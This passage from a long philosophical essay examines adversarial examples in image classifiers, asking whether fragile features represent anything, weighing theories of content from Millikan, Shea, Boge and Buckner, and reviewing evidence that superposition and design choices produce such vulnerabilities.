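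Ordinary training resembles the toy because it selects features only for their usefulness. The sum of the faint pixels gets a large weight because it correlates with the label. A feature that was just as fragile but useless would get no weight, while the single strong pixel, which is just as useful but robust, also gets a large weight. Fragility is therefore a by-product of selection for usefulness, as redness is a by-product of selection in the toy. Adversarial training changes the selection criterion, as changing the holes would in the toy, so that fragile features are no longer selected.

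Engineers can retrain a network under different conditions, whereas with animals we can usually only imagine what would have happened. The filtering experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes close to such a test. Once the filter had made non-robust features largely useless for predicting the labels, ordinary training produced a much more robust network. We would expect this result if ordinary training selects non-robust features for their usefulness.

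It is debatable whether training is selection in the required sense. Neander's definition of function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, refers to genotypes and the fitness of ancestors, and networks have neither. Other definitions are broader. Dretske allows functions that come from conditioning, and Garson would count as selection any process that keeps some things and discards others because of their effects, even if nothing reproduces. Training seems close enough to Garson's version, although gradient descent calculates which changes would help instead of trying out variants and keeping the best.

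By this standard, a useful non-robust feature has a function and a bug should not. Nakkiran's network, which became fragile by fitting wrong labels, complicates this. Fitting those labels lowered the loss, so training selected for the bends in the decision boundary around the mislabelled images. The network's fragility on ordinary images nearby was only a side effect. If lowering the training loss is enough to give something a function, then memorising a wrong label has a function. We could require success on new images instead, but those images play no part in training.

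### The frog's problem

A state's usefulness in training doesn't tell us what the state is about. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. For simplicity, they generally assume that frogs eat only flies. Frogs with this mechanism caught flies and survived, so the mechanism has a function. But the state that triggers the snap could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", because all three occurred together in the frog's past.

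The state behind GoogLeNet's "gibbon" output is in the same position. Its possible contents give different verdicts on the altered panda.

| What the state might mean | Is it correct for the altered panda? |
|---|---|
| There is a gibbon | No, if we go by what stood in front of the camera |
| There is gibbon-like texture | That depends on whether a pattern too faint to see counts as texture |
| A certain pixel statistic is high | Yes |

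Millikan interprets the state by looking at what uses it. In the frog, the state is used by the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, and the function of that mechanism is to provide food. The mechanism can do this in the normal way only if food is present when the state occurs, so the state means "frog food". In a classifier, the final weighted sum uses the state of the last hidden layer. During training, this sum produced correct labels when the state occurred in response to photographs of gibbons, which suggests that the state means "gibbon".

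This method may make the content too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, so perhaps the frog's state means "uninfected food". Similarly, the pattern behind "gibbon" helps only when nobody has tampered with the picture, so the classifier's state might mean "gibbon in an untampered photograph". Millikan replies that the frog's state could have such a content only if its visual system were sensitive to signs of infection, which it isn't. The same reply works for an ordinary classifier, since its training never required it to distinguish altered pictures from unaltered ones.

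According to Collier's *Seeing Past Causes*, Neander holds that a non-conceptual state has the content F if its function is to be caused by F, while a rival version says that its function is to covary with F. The difference could matter for photographs. If most pictures of gibbons show a forest, a state activated by those pictures also covaries with forests, so "forest" is a possible content on the rival theory. On Neander's theory it is not, unless the forest's own pixels help to activate the state.

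Many philosophers have tried to settle the frog's case by asking what would have happened if things had been different. If dark specks had been pellets, frogs would not have evolved to snap at them, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. By this reasoning, the frog's state means "fly". Similarly, the network would not have learned to use the texture if it had not been correlated with gibbons, and would have learned to use a different texture if gibbons had had one, so the network's state means "gibbon".

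Goode and Griffiths objected that this reasoning would make every state of every animal mean "something that improves fitness is here". If flies had not improved the frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something that did. Similarly, every state of a classifier would mean "this output lowers the loss", and none would be about gibbons.

They concluded that the frog's state has several contents at once, and that this is harmless because different sciences need different ones. An ecologist can say that the state represents a fly, and a neuroanatomist that it represents a moving black dot. Similarly, a zoologist could say that a network's state represents a gibbon, and an engineer who defends networks against attacks could say that it represents a pixel statistic.

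Artiga rejects this solution for two reasons. It makes content depend on an observer's purposes, which the theory was supposed to avoid. It also treats "fly" and "food" like "red" and "coloured", which describe the same property at different levels of detail. Something can't be red without being coloured, but a fly could fail to be food.

The second objection applies even more clearly to networks, because an adversarial example contains the pixel statistic but no gibbon. The indeterminacy therefore matters here, since it leaves open whether the network has misrepresented the panda. Artiga also thinks the argument from other circumstances fails, so we can't use it to choose "gibbon" either.

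Dretske's example of magnetic bacteria raises a further difficulty for classifiers. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. We could call this an error about oxygen, but the bacteria detect low oxygen only through magnetism, so we could equally say that they detect magnetic north and did so correctly. Dretske suggested at one point that a creature represents something like low oxygen, rather than just the magnetic cue, only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. GoogLeNet can detect gibbons only through pixels, and it can't learn another way once training ends.

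### Content as what explains success

The philosopher Nicholas Shea ties content to the explanation of successful behaviour. As Landau and Keren summarise his view, states acquire content when they play reliable roles in guiding a system's successful behaviour. Evolution, learning and design can all establish these roles. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a language model's training to determine what counts as success, since learning from feedback is one of the processes Shea allows.

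A classifier that uses only the total of the faint pixels gets 84% of its labels right. Its correct addition of the pixels explains why it gives the same answer every time. To explain why that answer is usually right, we also have to mention that the total correlates with the class. On Shea's approach, the total therefore represents the class, and misrepresents it under attack. This supports the usual verdict on adversarial examples better than correlation alone does. On the same approach, the zebra's false stripes have content if later layers rely on them, but the unused trace of brightness has none.

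For the gibbon, however, a full explanation might need two links, one from the state to a texture and one from the texture to the animal. Shea's approach excludes correlates that play no part in the explanation, but it may not determine whether the state represents the texture or the animal.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how researchers can directly test a state's role by changing the activity of a unit, or a group of units, and observing the output. If they set the activity that tracks brightness to zero and no output changes, the network wasn't using it. The paper notes that philosophers increasingly explain representation by both the information a state carries and how the system uses it, because neither seems enough alone.

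The dependence on history has an odd consequence. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact duplicate of a person by chance. The duplicate has no evolutionary or personal past, so on theories that require one its thoughts are about nothing. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly GoogLeNet's weights. The two networks would give the same output for every picture, yet only the trained one would misrepresent the panda. Shea holds that such a duplicate can acquire content once it starts to learn from feedback, but a classifier with fixed weights never does. (An ordinary copy of GoogLeNet is different, because people copied it after training had made it work.)

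It is also unclear when a network's states begin to have content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that selection-based theories explain what a state means in a system already organised to use it, but not how that organisation first arises. At the start of training, GoogLeNet's later layers had no established use for the outputs of the earlier ones. All the layers then changed together, so we shouldn't expect a particular moment when a faint texture came to represent gibbons.

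*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal activity did not correspond at least roughly to things in the world. Buckner's artefact proposal casts doubt on this inference. The migraine aura in Buckner's example predicted the forest without resembling anything in it, and no miracle was involved. Predictive success is good evidence that a state is connected to something in the world, but much weaker evidence about what that thing is or whether the state resembles it.

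### When networks agree

Some researchers look for representational content in what different networks have in common. They measure how similar one network's internal states are for each pair of images, do the same for another network, and compare the two sets of similarities. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that these patterns of similarity converge as models improve because the models are all approximating the same reality.

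Landau and Keren object that this measures only whether two networks organise their inputs alike. Both networks could group the same pictures together because of the animals in them, their texture or the way a camera compresses images. Gröger and colleagues found that much of the reported agreement disappeared once they corrected for the greater number of chance matches in large models. They attribute the remaining, more local agreement to structure relevant to particular tasks.

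The same issue arises when an adversarial example transfers from one network to another. If one perturbation makes two networks output "gibbon", they are probably responding to something similar, but the state they share may not represent "gibbon" in either network.

### Concepts and their stand-ins

Boge sets a higher standard, at least for concepts. A creature with a concept can combine it with others, use it when the thing it represents is absent, and revise it after new experience. In an example Boge takes from the philosopher Camp, a dog treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, which suggests that it can combine its representation of that dog with its representation of a partner or of a threat. The parrot Alex could compare pairs of unfamiliar objects and say whether they matched in colour or in shape, so it seems to have distinguished the two properties.

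Boge argues that networks have "functional concept proxies" instead. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not all. Boge's evidence includes a 2018 study in which Bau and colleagues examined a network that generates pictures. They found units whose activity matched trees, and as they set more of these units to zero, the pictures contained fewer trees. The units played the causal role of a tree concept when the network drew outdoor scenes.

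GoogLeNet's state for gibbons is at best a proxy by this definition. It can raise the score for "gibbon", but GoogLeNet can't combine it with its state for pandas to work out which animal is bigger. Nothing revises the state after training, either.

Boge draws on the same study for his main argument that the proxies fall short of concepts. Some of the generated bedrooms contained greyish-violet smudges, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching off the units responsible. People who understand what a bed is would never learn to associate beds with such smudges. Boge argues that if the network treats a smudge as belonging in a bedroom just as much as a bed does, we should doubt that anything is meaningful to it. A simpler explanation is that it has learned which groups of pixels tend to occur together.

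We could reply that odd content is still content. A child who believes that every bedroom contains a monster has a strange idea of bedrooms, but still knows what a bed is. Boge considers a similar reply, that the network has learned a concept of greyish-violet smudges, and finds it contrived when correlations between pixels explain the behaviour equally well. This seems a reasonable objection to calling the smudge a concept, but a less convincing one to saying that the network's states have content, because on the theories of selection and success a state gets its content from a correlation the system has learned to exploit.

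The smudges may also be a by-product. If they are, we can learn little from them about the units for beds, just as a heart's thumping doesn't count against its function of pumping. But we can't be sure they are a by-product. The researchers judged the pictures better without the smudges, but training rewarded the generator for fooling another network, and the smudges might have helped with that. Boge suggests that real photographs of beds may contain similar patterns too faint for people to see. If so, the smudges come from the data, and training might have rewarded the generator for keeping them.

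Boge also denies that the patterns networks learn have any content. The argument about recombination can't establish this on its own, since a state might have content without being a concept, as Neander's theory of non-conceptual states assumes. Boge expected the case for concepts in networks to improve once they took in several kinds of input. Models such as LLaVA take in both images and text, but they are vulnerable to small perturbations, a kind of failure that Boge treats as a sign of a mere proxy.

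### The same calculation with different meanings

Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result: the applicant earns £30,000, and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, observe that an attacker solves the same problem. If *f* is the classifier and *x* the original input, both look for:

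the *x*′ closest to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) = *y*′, where *y*′ is a different output from *f*(*x*)

Yet the applicant learns something from the answer, while we can't make sense of a list of tiny changes to the panda's pixels. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, said this is because adversarial examples usually make small changes to many inputs and because the altered pictures don't belong to the space of real images. Browne and Swift find neither reason sufficient. Other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is a simple change but no more enlightening. Adversarial pictures can also work after someone has printed them and photographed them with a cheap camera, so they can occur in the real world.

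Their own explanation is that the inputs differ in meaning. We know what income is and why a bank might care about it, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to us. A faint change to many pixels supports this view. We could explain that the classifier would have given the other label if each of 10,000 pixel values had been 0.02 lower, or if the picture had been very slightly darker. Both explanations describe the same change, but only the second helps a person.

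Browne and Swift hope researchers can find such descriptions for hidden units. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has an activity of 0.32. If the activity had been 0.87, the network would have answered "car". Real units are often harder to describe. Researchers found one that responds to several kinds of sports ball, but another that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

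On this account, a unit means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity correlates with whiskers, which brings back the disjunction problem. The hubcap neuron might respond to any bright circle. An attacker might also raise its activity from 0.32 to 0.87 without adding anything that people would call a hubcap. The explanation would then sound clear and correctly describe the neuron's activity, but it would be wrong about hubcaps.

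### Content that depends on correction

Selection theories explain a state's content by its past, while Buckner explains it by how learning would change the state. On this forward-looking theory, a state's content is the property that error-correcting learning would most probably lead it to indicate better, in the creature's environment, if learning revised it at all.

Buckner gives the example of a three-year-old girl who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past doesn't obviously show that she meant "cat" rather than "cat or tiger". But a child who discovers this mistake normally learns to tell them apart. We can call her remark a mistake because her idea was already developing into an idea of cats alone.

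The frog fails this test if it never stops snapping at pellets, however often they turn out not to be flies. Buckner then concludes that it lacks the more ambitious content "fly". It may still have a simpler content, close to what it can detect, because Buckner accepts that different kinds of learning and evolution can produce different kinds of content.

Buckner argues that this is not circular, because a creature can detect an error without already knowing what its state is supposed to mean. It only has to compare its expectations with what happens next. Someone who takes a wooden decoy for a duck expects it to quack. When it doesn't, the person can learn from the error without knowing in advance what the right idea of a duck would be.

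An ordinary image classifier does badly by this standard. After outputting "gibbon", it makes no prediction that it could check, and its weights stay fixed. It did correct its errors during training, but only because people supplied the labels. Buckner sets such supervised learning aside because the person who supplies the correct answers has already done the work that a theory of content should explain. So Buckner's theory does not support the verdict that GoogLeNet misrepresented the panda as a gibbon. At most, the classifier's state has modest content about appearances, which the altered picture may satisfy.

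Networks that learn by predicting missing or future parts of their input are better candidates for having representational content, since they can compute their own errors. In these networks, the content of a fragile feature might depend on the environment. If nobody tampers with the images, relying on a faint texture causes few prediction errors, so further learning would do little to reduce that reliance. If tampering is common, the errors are frequent, and further learning could shift the network towards a more stable feature. Two networks with the same weights could then have different contents because their future inputs differ. This follows from Buckner's theory, which makes content relative to an environment, but it means that we can't determine the content from the network alone.

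### Explaining an output by "fur"

People often explain a classifier's output in human terms, for example by saying it labelled a picture "cat" because of the fur. A network may well contain a state that fits this description. But Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which force explanations to look meaningful to people can hide features the network uses. In their view, getting explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network depends partly on how engineers train it.

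To say that a network produced an output because it detected fur, we need evidence that the network has an internal state that correlates with fur and that this state affected the output. Researchers can check both. It is harder to justify describing the state as "fur" rather than "fine texture" or "a certain pixel statistic", because all three descriptions predict the same labels for most photographs. For those photographs the choice hardly matters, and "fur" is convenient shorthand.

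The choice between the descriptions matters when they lead to different predictions. Suppose a faint perturbation switches the state off while the cat looks as furry as before. Someone who had explained the earlier output by fur would have expected the output to stay the same. We could keep the explanation by saying that the state now wrongly represents the fur as missing, but then we need a reason to think that the state was about fur in the first place. It is not enough that people notice fur in the pictures that activate the state. A better reason would be that fur itself, and not just a texture that usually accompanies it, explains why the network succeeds.

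Without such a reason, it is safer to say that the network responded to a pattern that usually goes with fur in photographs like these. This wording is clumsier, but it doesn't imply that the network will recognise fur in a cartoon or in a photograph of a cat behind a steamed-up window.

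## How to tell an artefact from a real pattern

Anyone who says that a network responded to "a pattern that usually goes with fur" still has to find out where the pattern came from. Buckner suggests sorting non-robust features into kinds and finding out which design choices produce each kind. The next step is triangulation, or checking a finding with several independent methods that are unlikely to share an error. After that, Buckner asks in the preprint whether changing the feature changes the thing itself, but in the published article he asks how well the feature would serve in an explanation.

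### Two ways to build a useful, fragile feature

The taxonomy begins with Goh, who looked for useful non-robust features among weighted sums of pixel values. With weights *a*, such a feature is:

*f*(*x*) = *a* · *x* / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the sum *a* · *x* across images. The attacker's best change doesn't depend on the image, apart from its sign, so robust usefulness splits into two terms:

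robust usefulness = E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] − ε · ‖*a*‖\* / *s*

The first term is ordinary usefulness. In the second, ε is the limit on the perturbation, and ‖*a*‖\* measures how far the sum can move within that limit. If the limit applies to each pixel, ‖*a*‖\* is the total of the weights, ignoring their signs. If it applies to the perturbation's overall length, ‖*a*‖\* is the length of *a*.

Goh applied this to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the main directions in which the pictures vary as features. The directions with the finest detail were less useful and less robust than the others, and no direction was clearly both useful and fragile. But Goh found two ways to construct features that were both.

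An **ensemble** adds up many features that are each fragile and nearly useless, with signs that make them all favour the same class:

Σ sign(E[*y* · *a*ᵢ · *x*]) · *a*ᵢ

A **containment** mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, where α is between 0 and 1:

(1 − α) · *a*(non-robust) + α · *a*(robust)

The sum of 10,000 faint pixels is an ensemble. We can make a containment by mixing the single strong pixel with a useless sum, which adds half of the faint pixels and subtracts the other half so that the label's contribution cancels. The table shows the result when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.02.

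| Feature | Usefulness | Loss under attack | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faint pixel | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Sum of 10,000 faint pixels (ensemble) | 0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Strong pixel | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Useless sum | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Equal mix of the strong pixel and the useless sum (containment) | 0.50 | 1.42 | −0.92 |

(Values can fall below −1 because the definition doesn't rescale the feature after the attack.)

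The containment and the ensemble both count as useful and non-robust, but we would treat them differently. The strong pixel could replace the containment, so Buckner regards containments as unwanted artefacts. The ensemble has no better part that could replace it, and Buckner thinks a mature science might keep such features. The preprint suggests we might call an ensemble a "texture" if we could recognise it.

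Buckner describes ensembles as useful and robust, whereas Goh's are useful and non-robust. The table supports Goh. Adding up the faint pixels multiplies both their usefulness and the loss under attack by about 71, so the sum is as easy to reverse as a single faint pixel.

As Engstrom and colleagues replied, containments can't explain the fixed-target result, because the attack reverses only their useless part. Goh had already noted that the experiment distinguishes the two constructions even though the formal definition doesn't, and said that finding a definition that does was an open problem.

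The taxonomy describes what a feature is made of but not where it comes from. The faint signals in an ensemble could come from fur, a camera's sensor or the network's early layers, and the arithmetic would be the same.

### An artefact with a known origin

Vision transformers are a good example of how researchers can trace an artefact. These networks cut a picture into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly mix information between the tokens. An attention map shows how much each patch contributes to the network's summary of the picture, and people often read it as a map of where the network is "looking". In many large vision transformers, the maps had bright spots on empty background, such as plain sky.

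In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues investigated the spots. They found that the tokens there had unusually large values and contained less information than other tokens about their own patch, such as its position, but more about the picture as a whole. They inferred that the network was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole picture. They then added a few extra tokens, called registers, that did not correspond to any patch, and retrained the networks. The spots disappeared from the maps, and the networks performed about as well as before or slightly better.

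A bright spot in the sky would mislead someone reading the map to find the important object. For that purpose the spot is an artefact, even though the network was using the token for something helpful. The evidence for the spot's origin is stronger than a correlation. The researchers proposed what the tokens were for, then changed the design to provide another place for that function. The spots disappeared although the pictures had not changed, so they could not have been a property of the sky.

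### Design choices and fragile features

Researchers have found several design choices that affect adversarial examples, but linking those choices to particular features is harder. One is batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch of images. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021) reported that it makes networks more vulnerable and adversarial examples transfer less well. The filtering experiment shows that batch normalisation can't be the whole cause.

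The network's architecture also affects where the fragility appears. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, divided by the typical distance between the outputs for two different images. By this measure, the first few layers of the older VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet, while an ordinary ResNet's early layers were more fragile. The later layers of VGG and AlexNet were not robust, which is consistent with the fragility building up through the network. But this measurement doesn't identify the patterns the fragile layers respond to or show whether those patterns are useful.

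### More features than dimensions

A more specific proposal is that superposition makes networks vulnerable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as representing more features than a layer has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's possible outputs, and the network can recover a feature's value by measuring how far the output extends along that direction. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so if the network stores three features in a plane, some of their directions must overlap.

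Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart and each has length 1:

- *v*₁ = (1, 0)
- *v*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- *v*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's output is *h* = *x*₁*v*₁ + *x*₂*v*₂ + *x*₃*v*₃, where the *x* values give the strength of each feature. To read out feature 1, the network multiplies *h* by *v*₁ coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, this gives:

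read-out of feature 1 = *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₃

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three read-outs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The shift in the other two read-outs is called interference. It does no harm here, because replacing negative numbers with zero restores the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if features 1 and 2 are both fully active, their read-outs are each 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time.

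An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary pictures rarely contain. Suppose the network detects feature 1 when its read-out is above 0.5, and a picture contains only feature 1, with strength 0.6. If the attacker can change each feature by 0.06, the best attack lowers feature 1 and raises the other two. The read-out falls by 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.12, to 0.48, and the network no longer detects the feature. If the feature directions were at right angles, the read-out would fall by only 0.06. In a real network, hundreds of small overlaps could add up, as the pixel changes did in the toy "cat" and "dog" classifier.

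If this is how adversarial examples work, part of the change in the "gibbon" score comes from features that are unrelated to gibbons but whose directions happen to overlap with the gibbon direction. That part of the change would be a good candidate for an artefact of the network, because a wider layer with separate directions would not produce it.

### Tests in small networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the proposal in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per dimension and were generally more vulnerable to attack. With attacks designed for these toy networks, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped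 when networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

This experiment changed the data as well as the amount of superposition, so something else about sparse data might affect vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis think sparser data would have hidden the relationship rather than created it, because a network with fewer active features should be harder to attack. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity, and overlaps in the ordinary network they examined were about twice as large as in its robust counterpart. However, robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so how the feature directions are arranged seems to matter too.

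*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the correct answer can be calculated even after an attack. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct class was the one with the most total evidence. The network had to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

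The researchers derived the attack that would best exploit the overlaps between directions and compared it with the attacks that a standard gradient method found. Their similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. An attack could then change the network's answer only by also changing the correct answer.

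This is strong evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples, at least in small networks. Stevinson and colleagues stress that adversarial examples can also occur without superposition. For example, an attacker can fool the toy "cat" and "dog" classifier, which stores no features in superposition.

### Tests in image classifiers

Evidence from larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a small number of learned directions. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong attack increased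 the average number of directions the autoencoders used for the last group of layers from 126 to 351.

They could not think of another reason for the smaller errors, but robust classifiers may simply represent fewer features, which would make their outputs easier to reconstruct even if no directions overlapped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that methods of this kind can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so successful reconstruction is only weak evidence of superposition.

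*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) gives some evidence that robust networks represent fewer features. Elimadi trained toy networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

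On this account, less superposition could result from robustness rather than cause it, so the ResNet18 comparison can't show that superposition made the ordinary classifier vulnerable. In Elimadi's experiment, the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and the network was trained to minimise squared errors, so losing a strong feature could add up to 900 times as much error as losing a weak one. The weak features were therefore easy to disturb, but the network had no labels to predict, so the experiment doesn't test whether those features would have been useful for classification.

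Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify CIFAR-10 images and varied the width of the layer just before the ten class scores. For each attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how the scores would change for all classes except the original and the target.

| Dimensions before the class scores | Accuracy without an attack | Average overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual changes |
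|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The narrowest networks were also the least accurate, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. However, overlaps also grew as the layer narrowed in ResNet-50 networks whose accuracy was more stable. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Engineers routinely use this penalty to prevent overfitting, so an ordinary training choice can increase interference.

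The table also shows that the explanation is weaker with ten dimensions, where attacks still succeeded but overlaps predicted little of what happened to the other scores. The tests cover only the class directions in the last layer. The faint patterns that lead from pixels to those directions arise in earlier layers, and they could come from the world, the way the dataset was made or the network.

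### Neurons with one main job

The superposition hypothesis became popular partly because it explained why many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that networks are much easier to read than researchers had thought. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and another 7% or so have two related ones.

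One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline that both share. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still seem to mix concepts.

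Even if Cammarata is right, neurons with one function per pole are compatible with superposition. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features, which need not line up with neurons. If we rotate two perpendicular directions together, each neuron may respond to both features even though the directions still don't overlap, so mixed neurons don't prove superposition.

Readable neurons don't rule out an artefact either. Suppose two neurons store four features, with A and C at opposite poles of the first neuron and B and D at opposite poles of the second. Each pole represents only one feature, but there are twice as many features as neurons. The read-out of A is the strength of A minus that of C, and the read-out of B is the strength of B minus that of D. The network correctly classifies an input with 0.5 of A and 0.4 of B as A. If an attacker adds 0.12 of C, the read-out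 of A falls to 0.38 and the network classifies the input as B, although it still contains more of A than of any other feature.

Cammarata's findings count against the idea that networks pack many unrelated features into each neuron. With only one feature per pole, a layer could store at most two features per neuron. But thezvi's *I Can See Everything* describes the claim as allowing small offshoots and some use of weak activations, and an attack could add up many weak effects. The audit also examined a language model, while the experiments on adversarial examples used image classifiers.

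### Can superposition explain learning from wrong labels?

A complete explanation of adversarial examples should also account for the relabelling experiments, in which networks trained on perturbed photographs with wrong labels learned to classify unperturbed ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

The three directions in a plane illustrate how this might work. For a perturbation of limited length, the attacker raises the read-out of feature 1 most by changing the three features in the proportions 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The largest part of this perturbation is the change to feature 1. A second network trained on such perturbations could learn that feature 1 goes with the label, which is also true of real inputs. The changes to the other two features raise the read-out only because the features' directions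 overlap in the first network.

In this example, feature 1 accounts for two thirds of the perturbation's squared length. If a network spreads 100 features as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, its share falls to a fifth, and the other 99 features make up the rest. Most of the perturbation would then come from the network's compression, but the part the second network learns from would still be a useful feature.

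Superposition is compatible with learning from wrong labels. It doesn't explain why the features are useful, but it may explain why a useful feature is fragile. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately from the directions that matter for a decision, and fragile in one where it interferes with them. Their toy task could test this explanation if researchers trained a second network on perturbed, relabelled inputs and gave it a layer wide enough to avoid superposition. If the explanation is right, the second network should learn the useful part of the perturbations even though the same attack cannot fool it.

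### When independent methods agree

Buckner takes triangulation from sociology, where no survey method is fully trustworthy and there is often no known correct answer to check against. If interviews, questionnaires and observation all give the same answer, that answer is less likely to be an artefact of one method. Researchers could similarly train many kinds of network on the same data and check whether a feature appears in all of them.

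The strength of this argument depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose each of three methods has a 20% chance of producing a particular false pattern. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three produce it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the error comes from something all three share, such as a type of layer, the chance is still 20%.

Transfer between networks of different designs is weaker evidence of a real pattern than it seems, because the networks usually learn from the same photographs and labels, by the same method of adjusting weights, and many contain similar layers.

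Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks show how separately trained networks can share an artefact. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks that started from different random weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence was strongly correlated, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't affect transfer, since the best attack depends only on the angles between directions. The shared pattern was still an artefact, because it came from interference that a wider layer would have avoided.

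A better test would change more than the architecture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports one that varied the whole way of learning. The researchers made CIFAR-10 pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using networks trained on labels. They then trained new networks on these pictures in four ways:

- **Supervised learning** predicts the labels.
- **Contrastive learning** matches two altered versions of the same picture.
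- **Masked image modelling** fills in hidden parts of a picture.
- **Diffusion** removes noise that the researchers have added.

To measure what each network had learned, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on its internal outputs. They divided the classifier's accuracy on test photographs by the accuracy of the same method when it learned from the original photographs, so a score of 1 means the features were as useful as the full pictures. The lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. If a method reached 80% accuracy with the original photographs, guessing would score about 0.125, so 0.307 is poor but may be better than chance.

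Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture that learned in different ways. Non-robust features taken from networks that learned in the other three ways also failed to transfer. Each way of learning therefore seems to have its own non-robust features, but the result doesn't show whether the method creates them or selects them from the faint patterns in photographs.

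The researchers also found that a feature's robustness in one kind of network did not transfer well to another. They trained networks on pictures that contained mainly robust features, then tested them with a stronger set of attacks than Ilyas and colleagues had used, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. Accuracy under attack was about 3.5% with supervised learning and 0.2% with contrastive learning.

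All four learning methods used the same photographs, so agreement among them would not rule out an artefact of the dataset. To test for that, researchers could photograph the same animals with different cameras and process the images with different software. The spectrometer provided this kind of independent check on the bulbuls' plumage.

Buckner acknowledges that triangulation depends on researchers knowing which design choices produce which features, because otherwise they can't tell what to vary. Changing the number of layers, for instance, wouldn't help identify an artefact that comes from skipping pixels.

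### Changing the feature to see whether the thing changes

Buckner proposes a more demanding test in the preprint, based on an idea from Plato's *The Sophist* that people often paraphrase as "to be is to have causal power". If a feature is real, we should be able to change other things by changing it. The cyclist's migraine aura fails this test because preventing it with medication changes nothing about the forest.

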